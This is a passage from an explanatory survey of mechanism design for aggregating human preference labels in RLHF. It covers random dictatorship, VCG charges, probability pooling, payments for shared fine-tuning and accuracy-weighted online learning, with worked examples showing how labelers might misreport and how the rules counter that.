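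Nobody can vote on every question a chatbot will face, so the developer has to infer most votes from a person's estimated weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave this estimation out of their theory, but when labels are noisy, people have a small reason to exaggerate. If a labeler's utility is 0.5 higher for one response than for the other, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that they will pick it 62% of the time. If they answer three times, a majority of their answers will favor it only 68% of the time. Always picking it ensures that the developer records the right vote. This exaggeration corrects noise in the labeler's own vote, but it may still change the outcome.

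Voters also depend on whoever chose the options. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had language models produce four responses to everyday prompts the usual way, sampling each one independently. On average, only 15% of the sets included a response that reflected traditional values, so someone who wanted one would usually have had nothing to vote for. Asking a model for four responses that represent diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

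### Drawing one labeler at random

A random dictatorship draws one person, using probabilities the developer fixed in advance, and deploys the system that person likes best. Its expected impact is the average of everyone's favorite impacts, weighted by those probabilities. The developer could equally draw a new person for each question and give that person's answer. This amounts to setting f_z to the weighted average of the votes, so random dictatorship belongs to the voting family and is also strategyproof and unanimous.

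If Finn, Gita and Hugo each have a one-third chance of being the labeler followed, the system chooses the brief option on the first question two-thirds of the time and the warm option on the second question also two-thirds of the time. Its expected impact is (1/6, 1/3).

The probabilities must not depend on what people report. The first version of the paper also required the developer to announce them ahead of time. In the revised version, Wojtowicz and colleagues say that honesty is best even for people who don't know the probabilities.

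Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the developer can use one model instead of drawing people at random and modeling each of them separately. Every impact strictly inside the feasible set comes from exactly one set of weights, apart from differences that have no effect on any of the questions. In the example, these weights are about 0.17 on brevity and 0.26 on warmth, which make the system choose the brief and warm options two-thirds of the time. In general, the developer can find the weights by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the share of people who favor each option. If the desired impact lies on the edge of the feasible set, as it does when everyone agrees, a model with large enough weights can come as close to it as the developer wants.

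The single model matches the lottery's expected impact, but it may answer individual questions differently. Suppose options differ on one feature, by 1 unit on half the questions and by 3 units on the rest, and 70% of people want more of it. The lottery chooses the option with more of the feature 70% of the time on both kinds of question. The single model chooses it about 59% of the time when the difference is 1 unit and 74% when it is 3 units. Everyone's average welfare is the same under both methods, provided the features capture what they care about. Someone with a special concern about one question might not consider the two methods equivalent.

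### How much welfare the rules can lose

These rules can produce very low social welfare, defined in this section as people's average utility relative to tossing a coin. In an earlier example, seventy people each gained 1 unit if the system answered A instead of B, and thirty each gained 5 units if it answered B instead of A. Summed over all hundred people, always answering B yields 40 units more than tossing a coin. A random dictatorship, which answers A 70% of the time, yields 16 units less than the coin, and majority voting, which always answers A, yields 40 units less.

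Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that any random dictatorship can end up with an arbitrarily small share of the best welfare, so long as the welfare measure counts more than one person. The damaging cases have the same pattern as this example, with a few people who care a lot and many who weakly want the opposite. They also prove that the loss in average welfare is at most

E[‖α_z‖] · Σₙ λₙ · ‖θₙ − θ̄‖

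where λₙ is the chance of drawing person n and θ̄ is the average of everyone's weights. The loss must therefore be small when people want similar things.

This doesn't contradict the 1/k bound of Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose proof assumes people can rank at least four responses in any order. In the voting model, each question has two options, and a person's preferences over the whole set of answers follow from one set of weights. Because of this restriction, majority voting on each question can be strategyproof without making anyone a dictator, though such voting doesn't guarantee high welfare.

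### Tests on four kinds of choice

The four datasets mentioned earlier, on which Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the loss for real preferences, are existing records of people's choices:

- **Kidney allocation.** Participants chose which of two patients should get a kidney, based on five features such as years of life gained and time spent waiting. Each answered about 400 questions. The data come from *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) and *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024).
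- **Food distribution.** Nineteen people involved with 412 Food Rescue, a charitable program, each made 45 choices about where a donation should go. The options had seven features, including poverty and distance.
- **Trolley problems.** The Moral Machine experiment asked people to choose between two groups of characters, such as children, doctors and dogs. Wojtowicz and colleagues kept participants who had given between 100 and 500 responses.
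- **Language-model responses.** Zhang and colleagues paid annotators in five countries to choose the best of four responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues converted these choices into pairs and kept the 2,387 annotators with at least 20 responses.

They estimated each person's weights from that person's own choices and treated the recorded questions as the ones a deployed system would face. They then calculated each rule's effect without training a new system. The random dictatorship gave everyone an equal chance of being selected.

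| Choices | Welfare lost under random dictatorship | Average majority margin | Accuracy of estimated weights on new choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Language-model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The losses are shares of the largest possible gain over coin tossing, so the random dictatorship kept about 84% of that gain in the kidney data. The majority margin is the difference between the shares of people on the two sides of a question, so a margin of 0.66 means a split of 83% to 17%.

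Larger majorities go with lower losses partly because of how the losses are calculated. The definitions imply that the share of welfare kept is an average majority margin, weighted toward questions on which the group has more at stake, with a margin counted as negative if the majority favors the option with lower total welfare. The more informative result is that the share kept exceeded the unweighted average margin in all four datasets, including 84% against 66% for kidneys and 58% against 41% for trolley problems. People tended to agree more when more was at stake, which is the reverse of the pattern that makes random dictatorship dangerous.

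The trolley figure is the least reliable. The estimated weights had a log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, of 1.005 on new choices. That is worse than the 0.693 from predicting 50% every time. Errors this large probably make people look more divided than they are. In the kidney data, by contrast, participants gave different answers to 6.9% of the questions they saw again, so no model of an individual could have been much more than 93% accurate on those.

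Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried a more flexible model of utility, with a squared term for each feature. Kidneys were the only case in which it predicted choices better on both accuracy and log loss. If the squared terms were right, a developer who maximized average welfare without them would lose 0.9% to 4.0% of that welfare. They don't report how the terms would change the welfare lost under random dictatorship.

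The language-model data may overstate how much a chatbot's users would disagree about ordinary responses. Zhang and colleagues had a model write responses that reflected different values, to bring out disagreements that the usual sampling would miss.

Some of the 2,387 annotators did worse than they would have under coin tossing, whether the developer followed one person at random (random dictatorship), maximized average welfare or pooled everyone's labels. When choices were nearly deterministic, random dictatorship produced the least variation in welfare between people. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a rule that maximizes average welfare while keeping everyone above a minimum. It gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum, so it isn't strategyproof in general. If the minimum is set as high as everyone can reach, the rule protects whoever is worst off,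 like the rule that Ann manipulated.

### When pooled training is strategyproof

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that, as the noise in the labels approaches zero, ordinary pooled training approaches a random dictatorship and so becomes strategyproof. This seems to contradict the Borda result, in which one false ranking changed the winning response.

The noise is part of the explanation. With Bradley-Terry labels, the pooled model's impact is the average of the impacts that each labeler's reported weights would have alone. Suppose 100 labelers judge responses A and B, and one of them values A at 1 unit more than B. If honest, this labeler picks A 73% of the time. Always picking A instead raises the chance that the system chooses A by about 0.27 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exaggerating one's true weights always helps in this setting, and that exaggerating more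 always helps a little more. Labelers who already choose their preferred response every time can't exaggerate any further.

The lie in the Borda example, though, worked even with noiseless labels, because the labeler cared about the single response the system would give when all four were available. In the voting model, the labeler instead cares about the system's choices on all six pairs. Suppose the labeler who falsely ranked B last values A, B, C and D at 3, 2, 1 and 0. The lie makes the pooled model more likely to choose A over B, but also more likely to choose C or D over B. Over a random pair, the lie lowers the labeler's expected utility by 0.1, so the labeler does better by ranking honestly.

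This calculation assumes that the system chooses between two responses with exactly the probabilities that the pooled model predicts. Developers often train the system further, which pushes it towards the response with the higher reward. If it always chooses that response, the labeler benefits from lying even when the choice is between only two responses. Honest labels put B above A, whereas the lie produces the labeler's true ranking of A, B, C, D.

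The theorem also requires questions to occur as often in training as they do in use. These conditions are easier to meet for a system that decides which of two patients gets a kidney than for a chatbot, which has a huge number of possible answers. Labelers still have an incentive to misreport when a chatbot is trained on pooled comparisons.

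## Charging labelers for their influence

Majority voting and random dictatorship don't account for how much labelers care about the outcome. Asking labelers how much they care gives them a reason to exaggerate, and charging them for their influence on the outcome removes that reason.

The standard charge comes from the VCG mechanism, developed in papers by William Vickrey (1961), Edward Clarke (1971) and Theodore Groves (1973). Each participant states how much money each possible outcome is worth to them. The mechanism selects the outcome with the highest total stated value and charges each participant for the loss their report imposes on everyone else.

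Suppose three groups share an AI system and have to choose between policies a and b:

| | Value of a | Value of b | Others' total if this group stays out | Others' total under b | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Policy b wins by 7 to 6. Without group 2, a would win by 6 to 3, so group 2's report lowers the others' total value by 3. Group 2 pays that amount for a policy worth 4 to it. Group 3 likewise pays 2 for a policy worth 3 to it. Group 1 doesn't change the result, so it pays nothing.

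Group 1 could get policy a by claiming that it is worth 8. But it would owe 7, the value the other groups would lose, for a policy worth only 6 to it. Group 2 can't save money by claiming less than 4, because its charge depends on what the others reported. It pays 3 as long as b wins, but if it claims less than 3, a wins. If groups paid what they claimed, group 2 would want to claim just over 3.

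In general, let bᵢ(x) be the value participant i reports for outcome x, and let x* be the outcome with the highest reported total. Participant i pays

cᵢ = max over x of Σ_{j≠i} bⱼ(x) − Σ_{j≠i} bⱼ(x*)

Participant i's report can't change the first term. If i's true values are vᵢ, i therefore does best after the charge when the rule chooses the outcome x that maximizes vᵢ(x) + Σ_{j≠i} bⱼ(x). An honest report makes the rule maximize this sum, so honesty is a dominant strategy. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that people may rank the outcomes in any order, whereas everyone prefers a smaller charge to a larger one for the same outcome x.

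The charge would have stopped Ann's lie under the rule that maximizes average utility. Her false report replaced a response worth 1/2 each to her and Ben with one worth 3/4 to her and nothing to him. She would have owed Ben's loss of 1/2, leaving her with 1/4.

The mechanism also lets labelers show how much they care. In the earlier example, where seventy labelers slightly preferred answer A and thirty strongly preferred answer B, B wins by 150 to 70. Nobody pays, because B would still win if any one labeler were removed. One of the seventy could make A win by claiming to value it at more than 81, but would have to pay 81 for a result worth 1 to them.

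### Two liars instead of one

This guarantee covers only one person lying at a time. If groups 2 and 3 agree that each will claim b is worth 7, neither pays, because b would win even if one of them stayed out. Here b would also have won with honest claims, so the only effect is that the developer collects no money. But if b is really worth 1 to each of them, the same claims replace a policy worth 6 in total with one worth 2, still at no charge. Neither group has a reason to break the agreement, because the other's claim is already enough to make b win.

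Collusion can also work in large groups. Among the hundred labelers, two of A's supporters can win by each claiming that A is worth 83. If either one were removed, A would still lead by 151 to 150, so neither pays anything. A's win reduces total welfare from 150 to 70. One person with two accounts could do the same. If the developer capped each claim at 5 units, 22 of A's supporters would have to collude to win without paying, which is still fewer than a third of them.

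### Pooling probabilities

The first detailed proposal to use such charges in RLHF came from Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. Instead of choosing the best response to a prompt, each labeler reports a probability for each response, which shows how much they favor it. If Pᵢ(a) is the probability that labeler i gives response a, the pooled opinion is

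pool(a) = (Σᵢ Pᵢ(a)^α)^(1/α) / Σ_{a′} (Σᵢ Pᵢ(a′)^α)^(1/α)

The denominator makes the pooled probabilities add up to 1. The developer chooses α, and setting it to 1 gives the ordinary average of the labelers' probabilities. At α = 0, where the formula doesn't apply directly, the rule uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the N labelers' probabilities for a response and takes the Nth root. As α falls towards minus infinity, each response's pooled probability comes to depend only on the lowest probability that any labeler gave it.

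That last rule is easy to manipulate. In an example from Park and colleagues, one labeler's honest opinion of two responses is (0.6, 0.4), and everyone else's is (0.2, 0.8). The lowest probabilities for each response are 0.2 and 0.4, which normalize to a pooled opinion of (1/3, 2/3). If the first labeler instead reports (13/15, 2/15), the pooled opinion becomes (0.6, 0.4), which matches their honest opinion, however many other labelers there are.

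To prevent this, Park and colleagues give labeler i the utility

uᵢ = −d(pᵢ, pool) − cᵢ

where pᵢ is the labeler's true opinion, d measures the distance between two opinions and cᵢ is the charge. The pooled opinion is the one with the smallest total distance from the reports. The charge follows the VCG pattern:

cᵢ = Σ_{j≠i} d(Pⱼ, pool) − min over q of Σ_{j≠i} d(Pⱼ, q)

Labeler i's charge equals the amount by which their report increases the distance between the other labelers and the pooled opinion. Park and colleagues prove that honesty is then a dominant strategy and that the result maximizes social welfare. Their model defines social welfare as minus the total distance between the labelers' true opinions and the pooled one, without counting the charges.

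In this example, α = 1 and d is the KL divergence of the pooled opinion from the labeler's own. Iris thinks the first response should have a probability of 0.6, and two other labelers each report 0.2.

| Iris reports | Pooled probability | Distance from her true opinion | Charge | Total cost to Iris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.33 | 0.148 | 0.087 | 0.236 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.036 | 0.310 | 0.346 |

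The charge makes Iris better off being honest, when she would otherwise gain by exaggerating. The other two labelers also pay about 0.02 each, because each moves the average a little.

A general VCG calculation can be impractically slow when there are many possible outcomes. In this version, the developer can compute the pooled opinion and the charges with ordinary gradient descent.

The honesty and welfare guarantees require the distance to match the pooling rule. Park and colleagues show that each value of α is optimal for a particular distance, a variant of the Rényi divergence. A developer who chooses α is therefore assuming something about what labelers lose when the pooled opinion differs from theirs. If the developer chose α because it seemed fair, and labelers' real losses followed some other distance, neither guarantee would hold.

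### What a unit of distance is worth

The utility formula subtracts a sum of money from a distance, so it assumes that one unit of distance costs every labeler one unit of money. Suppose a unit of distance is worth 5 units of money to Iris. Her total cost is then 0.83 if she is honest and 0.49 if she reports a probability of 1, so she gains by lying. In the example with three groups, a participant who cared five times as much could report values five times as large. A labeler who reports only probabilities can't do this, so the method lacks one of the main attractions of VCG, which is that people can state how much they care.

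Letting labelers name amounts of money would solve that problem, but a rule that maximizes total value in money favors the rich, who can afford to claim more because a dollar matters less to them.

Park and colleagues also assume that labelers care about the pooled opinion. If they care about the final policy instead, the charge may not be enough to keep them honest. Suppose the developer fits rewards to the pooled opinion and trains on them with β = 5, starting from a model that gives both responses equal probability. The trained system gives the first response 3% of the time if Iris reports honestly and 34% of the time if she exaggerates. If a system that always gave the first response were worth 1 unit to her, exaggerating would gain her 0.31 units and add only 0.22 to her charge.

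The paper's experiments test how well reward models tailored to particular labelers predict choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and they show what several ways of combining rewards produce. They involve neither charges nor strategic labelers, so they don't address any of the questions above.

### Charging people who expect to be paid

Developers usually pay labelers, and contractors would presumably find other work if they had to pay to label. *VickreyFeedback* (2024), which applies auction ideas to the collection of preference data, describes the cost of human preferences as a bottleneck in developers' budgets.

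Park and colleagues acknowledge that most RLHF systems don't charge labelers, but argue that charging them would be reasonable and possible. They suggest that a government regulating large models might impose the charges as taxes, or that a company such as OpenAI might adjust each labeler's pay.

A developer could also pay each labeler a flat fee and deduct the charge from it. Because the fee doesn't depend on the labeler's answers, honesty remains a dominant strategy. If the fee is larger than any possible charge, every labeler earns money overall.

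However, this works only for labelers who care about the result. Suppose Iris is a contractor who has no interest in how the model behaves and wants only to avoid deductions. She can keep her whole fee by reporting 0.2, the same as the other two labelers. The charge therefore rewards her for guessing what others will say, whatever she really thinks. Rewarding contractors for careful work requires a different kind of payment.

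Charges make more sense for people who will use the model themselves. If Iris stayed out, the pooled probability would be 0.2 and her distance from it would be 0.38. If she takes part honestly, her distance and the charge add up to 0.24. Under VCG, an honest participant is never worse off than if they had stayed out and still been affected by the result.

### Groups that buy a shared model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem of charging paid workers by studying customers, who would have to pay for training anyway. Several groups, such as departments of a company or hospitals in the same city, buy a fine-tuning service and share the resulting language model. Each group reports its size and a reward model describing what it wants.

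If group i has wᵢ members and reward function rᵢ, the platform trains the policy π that maximizes

S(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ · E[rᵢ(y)] − D(π, π_base)

Here D is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, such as a multiple of the KL divergence. The platform requires nonnegative rewards and puts them on a common scale, for example by setting each group's highest reward to 1.

Sun and colleagues prove that, without charges, a group can nearly always gain by lying about its rewards. If a group's rewards are all above zero and not all equal, it can always gain by understating the reward of its least favorite response, whatever the other groups report, provided that training leaves every response with some probability. If the lowest reward is already zero, the group can still misstate the rewards of responses between its least and most favorite. Sun and colleagues derive a condition under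 which this benefits the group and argue that the condition is very likely to hold.

They calculate the charge by counting the penalty as part of what the other participants want. Let S₋ᵢ be the objective without group i's reward but with the penalty, and let π₋ᵢ be the policy that maximizes it. Group i pays S₋ᵢ(π₋ᵢ) − S₋ᵢ(π), where π is the policy trained on everyone's reports. This charge depends directly on the final policy, unlike that of Park and colleagues.

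Suppose two groups, each with one member, share a model that can answer A or B. Group 1's rewards are 1 for A and 0.5 for B, and group 2's are 0 for A and 1 for B. The starting model gives both answers equal probability, and the penalty is 0.2 times the KL divergence.

| Group 1's reported reward for B | Chance of answer A | True value to group 1 | Charge | Value minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
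| 0.5 (honest) | 8% | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

The charge also removes the incentive to overstate a group's size. It works because the objective is a sum of separate contributions from each group. Sun and colleagues point out that the charge can't be used with MaxMin-RLHF, which protects whoever appears worst off, because that objective can't be split up this way.

The platform has little freedom to use a different charge. When the penalty is based on the KL divergence, Sun and colleagues prove that any other charge that makes honest reporting a dominant strategy can differ from theirs only by an amount that the group's own report doesn't affect. The platform also can't add a fixed joining fee if it wants to guarantee that no honest group loses money. Without such a fee, it may not cover the cost of training, because VCG charges can add up to zero, as they did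 in the example with a hundred labelers.

The model assumes that one unit of reward is worth one unit of money to each member. If it is worth five units of money to every member of a group, the group does best by claiming to have five times as many members, provided the platform accepts a number that large. The reported size then acts as a bid, so the rule still maximizes value in money but does not give each person equal weight, even if the platform wants it to.

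Estimated rewards also contain errors. Sun and colleagues prove that if every reward the platform uses is within ε of the one reported, group i can gain at most 2wᵢε by misreporting its rewards. A group of five whose rewards are off by up to 0.02 could gain at most 0.2, compared with a highest possible value of 5. Sun and colleagues argue that such a group may not find it worthwhile to work out the best lie.

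### Why the best policy has to be found exactly

Calculating the charges for ten groups requires eleven training runs, one with everybody's reports and ten that each leave out one group. Sun and colleagues offer two shortcuts. The platform can look for each π₋ᵢ among the intermediate models it saved during the main run. This requires no further training, but a group's own report influences which models are available, so honesty is no longer guaranteed. Alternatively, the platform can run the additional training but stop early. This preserves the guarantee but may produce a negative charge, meaning the platform has to pay the group.

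The main run poses a more basic problem. In *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) point out that VCG guarantees honesty only if the rule finds the exact optimum, which is infeasible for a language model. Honest reporting is in a participant's interest because it makes the rule maximize what the participant wants. If training falls short of the maximum, a false report might happen to lead to a policy the participant prefers.

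A rule can avoid this by choosing exactly from a smaller set of options. Soumalias and colleagues do this for advertisers who pay to influence a chatbot's answers. A language model writes several candidate replies to a user's question, and each advertiser scores them. The system then draws one reply at random, giving more weight to those with a high total score and those that the platform's own model considers likely. The charge leaves an honest advertiser i with an expected utility of

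τ · log Σⱼ π₋ᵢ(yⱼ) · exp(rᵢ(yⱼ) / τ)

where rᵢ(yⱼ) is the advertiser's value for candidate yⱼ, π₋ᵢ(yⱼ) is the chance of drawing that candidate if the advertiser had stayed out, and τ sets how closely the answers must follow the platform's model. This works out to the charge of Sun and colleagues with a KL penalty, applied only to the candidates. Honesty is therefore dominant even with a handful of candidates. In 1,250 simulated runs with two invented advertisers each, twenty candidates were enough to come close to the estimated ideal.

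Soumalias and colleagues say their method could be used wherever it is reasonable to charge participants. But they guarantee a non-negative expected utility only for advertisers who don't assign a negative value to any candidate reply, because a reply may harm an advertiser who never took part.

Sun and colleagues also chose from a limited set in their experiments. They trained versions of Llama 2 on separate reward models, blended these versions in different proportions and selected the best blend. In one task, a group that wanted harmless answers shared a model with a group that wanted funny ones. In the other, one group wanted good summaries and the other wanted faithful ones. The group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

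Sun and colleagues tested two lies a group could tell. It could overstate its size, or exaggerate its own rewards while subtracting some of the other group's. Both lies gave the group a model it preferred, but once they deducted the charge, honesty gave the highest utility in every case they report.

These results show that the incentive to lie exists with real language models and that the charge can outweigh it. The groups and their lies were simulated, so the results don't show how people would respond to such charges. The guarantee also doesn't cover a platform that builds its set of blends from the reported reward models, because the groups could then influence the set itself.

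### Learning what people would pay from their comparisons

Few labelers could write down a reward function or say what a policy is worth to them in dollars. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) calculates VCG payments from the pairwise comparisons that RLHF already uses.

In one setting studied, a planner divides a task among N people, each of whom bears a private cost that is a weighted sum of d known features. The planner asks each person to compare K pairs of possible allocations, chosen to be as informative as possible, and fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers. It then selects the allocation with the lowest total estimated cost. The planner pays the participants instead of charging them because they are providing a service, and it bases each person's payment on how much their participation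 saves the others.

The estimates contain errors, so the guarantees are approximate. With probability at least 1 − δ, nobody can gain more than ε by answering dishonestly, where ε is roughly

d · √(log(1/δ) / K)

apart from constants and further logarithms. Four times as many comparisons cut this in half. An honest participant loses at most ε by taking part. If everyone is honest, the total cost exceeds the lowest possible one by at most about Nε. The guarantees require more than d(d + 1)/2 comparisons per person, or more than 120 for 15 features.

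These guarantees avoid some limitations of the median method. They cover any pattern of false answers, including one that changes during the questioning, and they don't require a policy for every combination of features. Since the rule minimizes total cost instead of following the median person, it also accounts for how much people care, and more comparisons bring the result closer to the best one. All of this requires the ability to pay or charge the participants.

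Landolt and colleagues also consider a planner who makes the same kind of decision repeatedly. The planner alternates between asking questions and using the answers, and the periods of use get longer as the estimates improve. While asking questions, it pays a fixed amount per comparison, whatever the answer. Over T rounds, the total a person can gain by lying and the total an honest participant can lose each grow no faster than about d · T^(2/3). The whole group's excess loss, called regret, grows no faster than N times that rate. The averages per round therefore shrink as T^(−1/3), so halving them takes eight times as many rounds.

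The method was tested on a simulated electricity market in which households change their heating or cooling to help balance the grid. The households' cost parameters were random numbers between 0.1 and 0.5. One household answered as if its parameters were higher or lower than they were, and the table gives its largest change in utility across repeated simulations with 1,000 comparisons.

| Shift in the household's cost parameters | If the planner pays the estimated cost | With VCG payments |
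|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| −0.1 | −0.14 | +0.01 |
| +0.1 | +0.19 | +0.03 |
| +0.2 | +0.22 | +0.01 |

Labelers gain a lot by overstating their costs if the planner simply reimburses what they report, but very little under VCG. The simulation covered only these four lies, and it generated every answer from the same model that the planner used to interpret the answers.

The mathematics might apply to language models too, because the theory allows each person's cost to depend on the whole allocation, and a policy that everyone shares could serve as the allocation. Landolt and colleagues don't attempt this extension. They note that VCG payments don't have to sum to zero, so the planner may lose money.

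It is also difficult to infer amounts of money from comparisons. The fixed payments don't help, because they are the same for both options. The scale comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which more consistent choices indicate stronger preferences. Landolt and colleagues assume that the planner knows how noisy each person's answers are. Suppose two people would each pay 1 dollar to have option A instead of B, but one picks A 73% of the time and the other, who reads more carefully, picks it 88% of the time. A planner who assumed both were equally noisy would conclude that A is worth 1 dollar to the first person and 2 dollars to the second, and would give the careful reader twice the weight.

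## Giving accurate labelers more weight over time

A developer who can't charge labelers could instead reward honest ones by giving them more influence. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, object that payments involve complicated billing and that existing payment schemes collect feedback only once. They propose collecting feedback repeatedly and giving more weight in later rounds to labelers whose earlier reports turned out to be accurate.

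Each round, which might last a week, has three stages:

1. The developer sends pairs of responses to N labelers. For each pair, a labeler privately holds some probability that the first response is the better one, and reports a probability that may or may not be the same.
2. The developer takes a weighted average of the reports and trains the policy on it with direct preference optimization. Everyone's weight starts at 1.
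3. The developer puts the new policy into use, learns which response in each pair customers prefer, and updates the weights.

If eᵢ is labeler i's average squared error in a round, counting the customers' choice as 1 for the first response and 0 for the second, the update is

new wᵢ = old wᵢ · (1 − α · eᵢ)

where α sets how harshly the rule punishes errors. Hao and Duan assume that a labeler wants the largest possible total weight over all T rounds.

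Labelers then do best by reporting what they believe. If a labeler believes that customers will choose the first response with probability b and reports q, their expected squared error is (q − b)² + b(1 − b), which is smallest when q = b. A labeler who believes 0.8 expects an error of 0.16 from reporting 0.8 and 0.20 from reporting 1.

### Three labelers over two rounds

Suppose there is one pair per round, α is 0.4, and customers prefer the first response both times.

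| | Round 1 report | Squared error | New weight | Round 2 report | Squared error | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.980 |
| Kira | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.936 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.842 |
| Leo | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.744 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.503 |

In round 2, the updated weights give an estimate of 0.50, compared with 0.47 under equal weights. By the end, Jonas has 42% of the total weight and Leo has 22%.

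Weights never rise under this rule, so accurate labelers gain influence only because others lose weight faster. If newcomers also start at 1, Leo could double his weight by opening a new account.

### The regret bound

The developer doesn't know in advance who will be most accurate. Hao and Duan therefore measure regret, which is the total squared error of the weighted average minus that of the labeler who turns out to be best. They prove that it is at most

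3 · √(T · ln N / 2), if α = (2/3) · √(2 ln N / T)

Regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. (The proof requires α to be below 1/2. For three labelers and two rounds the formula gives 0.70, so the bound doesn't cover the example above.)

The bound shrinks slowly. With ten labelers and weekly rounds, it is about 0.45 per round after a year. A developer who ignored the labelers and always estimated 50% would have a squared error of only 0.25. The bound doesn't fall below that until week 166, although actual regret may be much smaller.

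Hao and Duan prove that regret can grow in proportion to T under both the plain average and the median. The plain average gives reliable labelers no extra weight, so if one labeler in ten is always right and the other nine are always wrong, it is off by 0.9, for a squared error of 0.81 in every round. Lying does not cause this failure, because everyone's weight stays at 1 under plain averaging, and labelers who care only about weight have no reason to misreport.

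Their argument against the median does involve lying. They assume that a labeler has weight only when the developer selects that labeler's report as the median. Labelers then try to guess the middle report, and all reporting the same arbitrary number is an equilibrium. The earlier result that the median is strategyproof still holds, because it applies to people who want the outcome to be close to their own ideal, whereas these labelers want their report to be the median, wherever it falls.

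### Weight and share of the weight

In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) had already studied the same update with forecasters who want credibility, such as pollsters rated by a website. They observed that when the update uses squared error, it gives these forecasters no reason to lie.

A labeler's influence on a weighted average depends on their share of the total weight. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) point out in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that doubling everyone's weight changes nobody's influence. They show that if people care about their share, reporting truthfully is no longer always their best strategy under the weight update.

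Suppose Jonas thinks the two responses are equally likely to win, and knows that Kira and Leo will both report 0. If the first response wins, Kira and Leo will lose a lot of weight, so any weight Jonas keeps will be a larger share of the total. He therefore does best by reporting slightly more than 0.50, which breaks the guarantee. The gain is tiny, though. With equal starting weights and α = 0.4, reporting 0.53 instead of 0.50 only raises his expected share from 36.95% to 36.96%.

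Freeman and colleagues repair it by updating the shares directly:

new share = old share · (1 − η · (own error − weighted average error))

where η plays the role of α. Their regret bound is 2√(T ln N), slightly lower than Hao and Duan's, which works out to about 2.12√(T ln N). In a test on forecasts of 267 American football games, the repaired rule was about as accurate as the ordinary one when both received the same forecasts. However, it guarantees honesty only from people who look one round ahead.

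*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) extends truthfulness guarantees to people who care about their chance of selection in any future round, provided they regard the rounds as independent. With N labelers and T rounds, the regret bound rises to roughly √(TN), almost five times √(T ln N) for a hundred labelers.

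### The mobile-crowdsourcing version

In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) extend the 2024 work, which they describe as the conference version. The update and the main regret bound are the same, but the labelers are now phone users who report on things like traffic or whether a radio channel is busy.

The paper says these workers want "influence or payment" but represents both by total weight, and it doesn't specify how the platform would convert weight into money. If the platform paid each worker in proportion to their weight, the honesty proof would apply directly, though everyone's pay would fall over time. But if it divided a fixed budget according to weight, workers would care about their share, and the problem that Freeman and colleagues identified would return.

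The later paper still lists the median among the methods that aren't truthful, but it no longer includes a proof of this. It proves only that the median's regret can grow in proportion to T, even when everyone is honest, because the median ignores past accuracy. The paper also adds several results:

- **Exponential penalties.** Hedge, a standard method that multiplies weights by exp(−η · error), isn't truthful. With η = 0.4, a worker who believes 0.8 does best by reporting about 0.84. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) explains that honesty is best when the update is linear in the error, which an exponential isn't.
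- **Newcomers.** A more accurate newcomer who starts with less weight eventually overtakes an established worker. With five workers, 500 rounds, a tenfold disadvantage and an average squared error that is lower by 0.2, this takes at most 216 rounds.
- **Mistaken checks.** If the platform records the wrong outcome with probability ε, independently of the reports, a worker's best report differs from their belief by at most ε, and the bound on regret per round rises by 2ε.

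The paper also claims regret of order √T when the platform can hear from only one worker per round, but the proof contains an error. One step replaces 1/N with 2β/N as an upper bound, where the parameter β keeps every weight above a minimum. This is valid only if β is at least 1/2, but the paper sets β to shrink towards zero as T grows. The claim also looks doubtful because, if even the best worker keeps making some errors, all the weights eventually fall to about β and the platform goes back to choosing workers almost uniformly at random. Komiyama and colleagues prove a bound of roughly T^(2/3) · N^(1/3) for their version of this problem and suspect that no truthful method can improve on T^(2/3).

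### What the experiments tested

The 2024 paper used summaries of Reddit posts, but randomly generated both the labelers' preferences and the customers' choices. Regret per round fell over time under the new rule but not under the average or the median.

The 2026 paper first simulated five workers of varying accuracy. The best worker's reports differed from the truth by 0–0.1, and the worst worker's by 0.75–0.85. With 20 questions per round, the best worker's share of the weight rose from 20% to over 90% in 500 rounds. When the platform heard from one worker per round, the best worker's share reached nearly 80% after 2,500 rounds.

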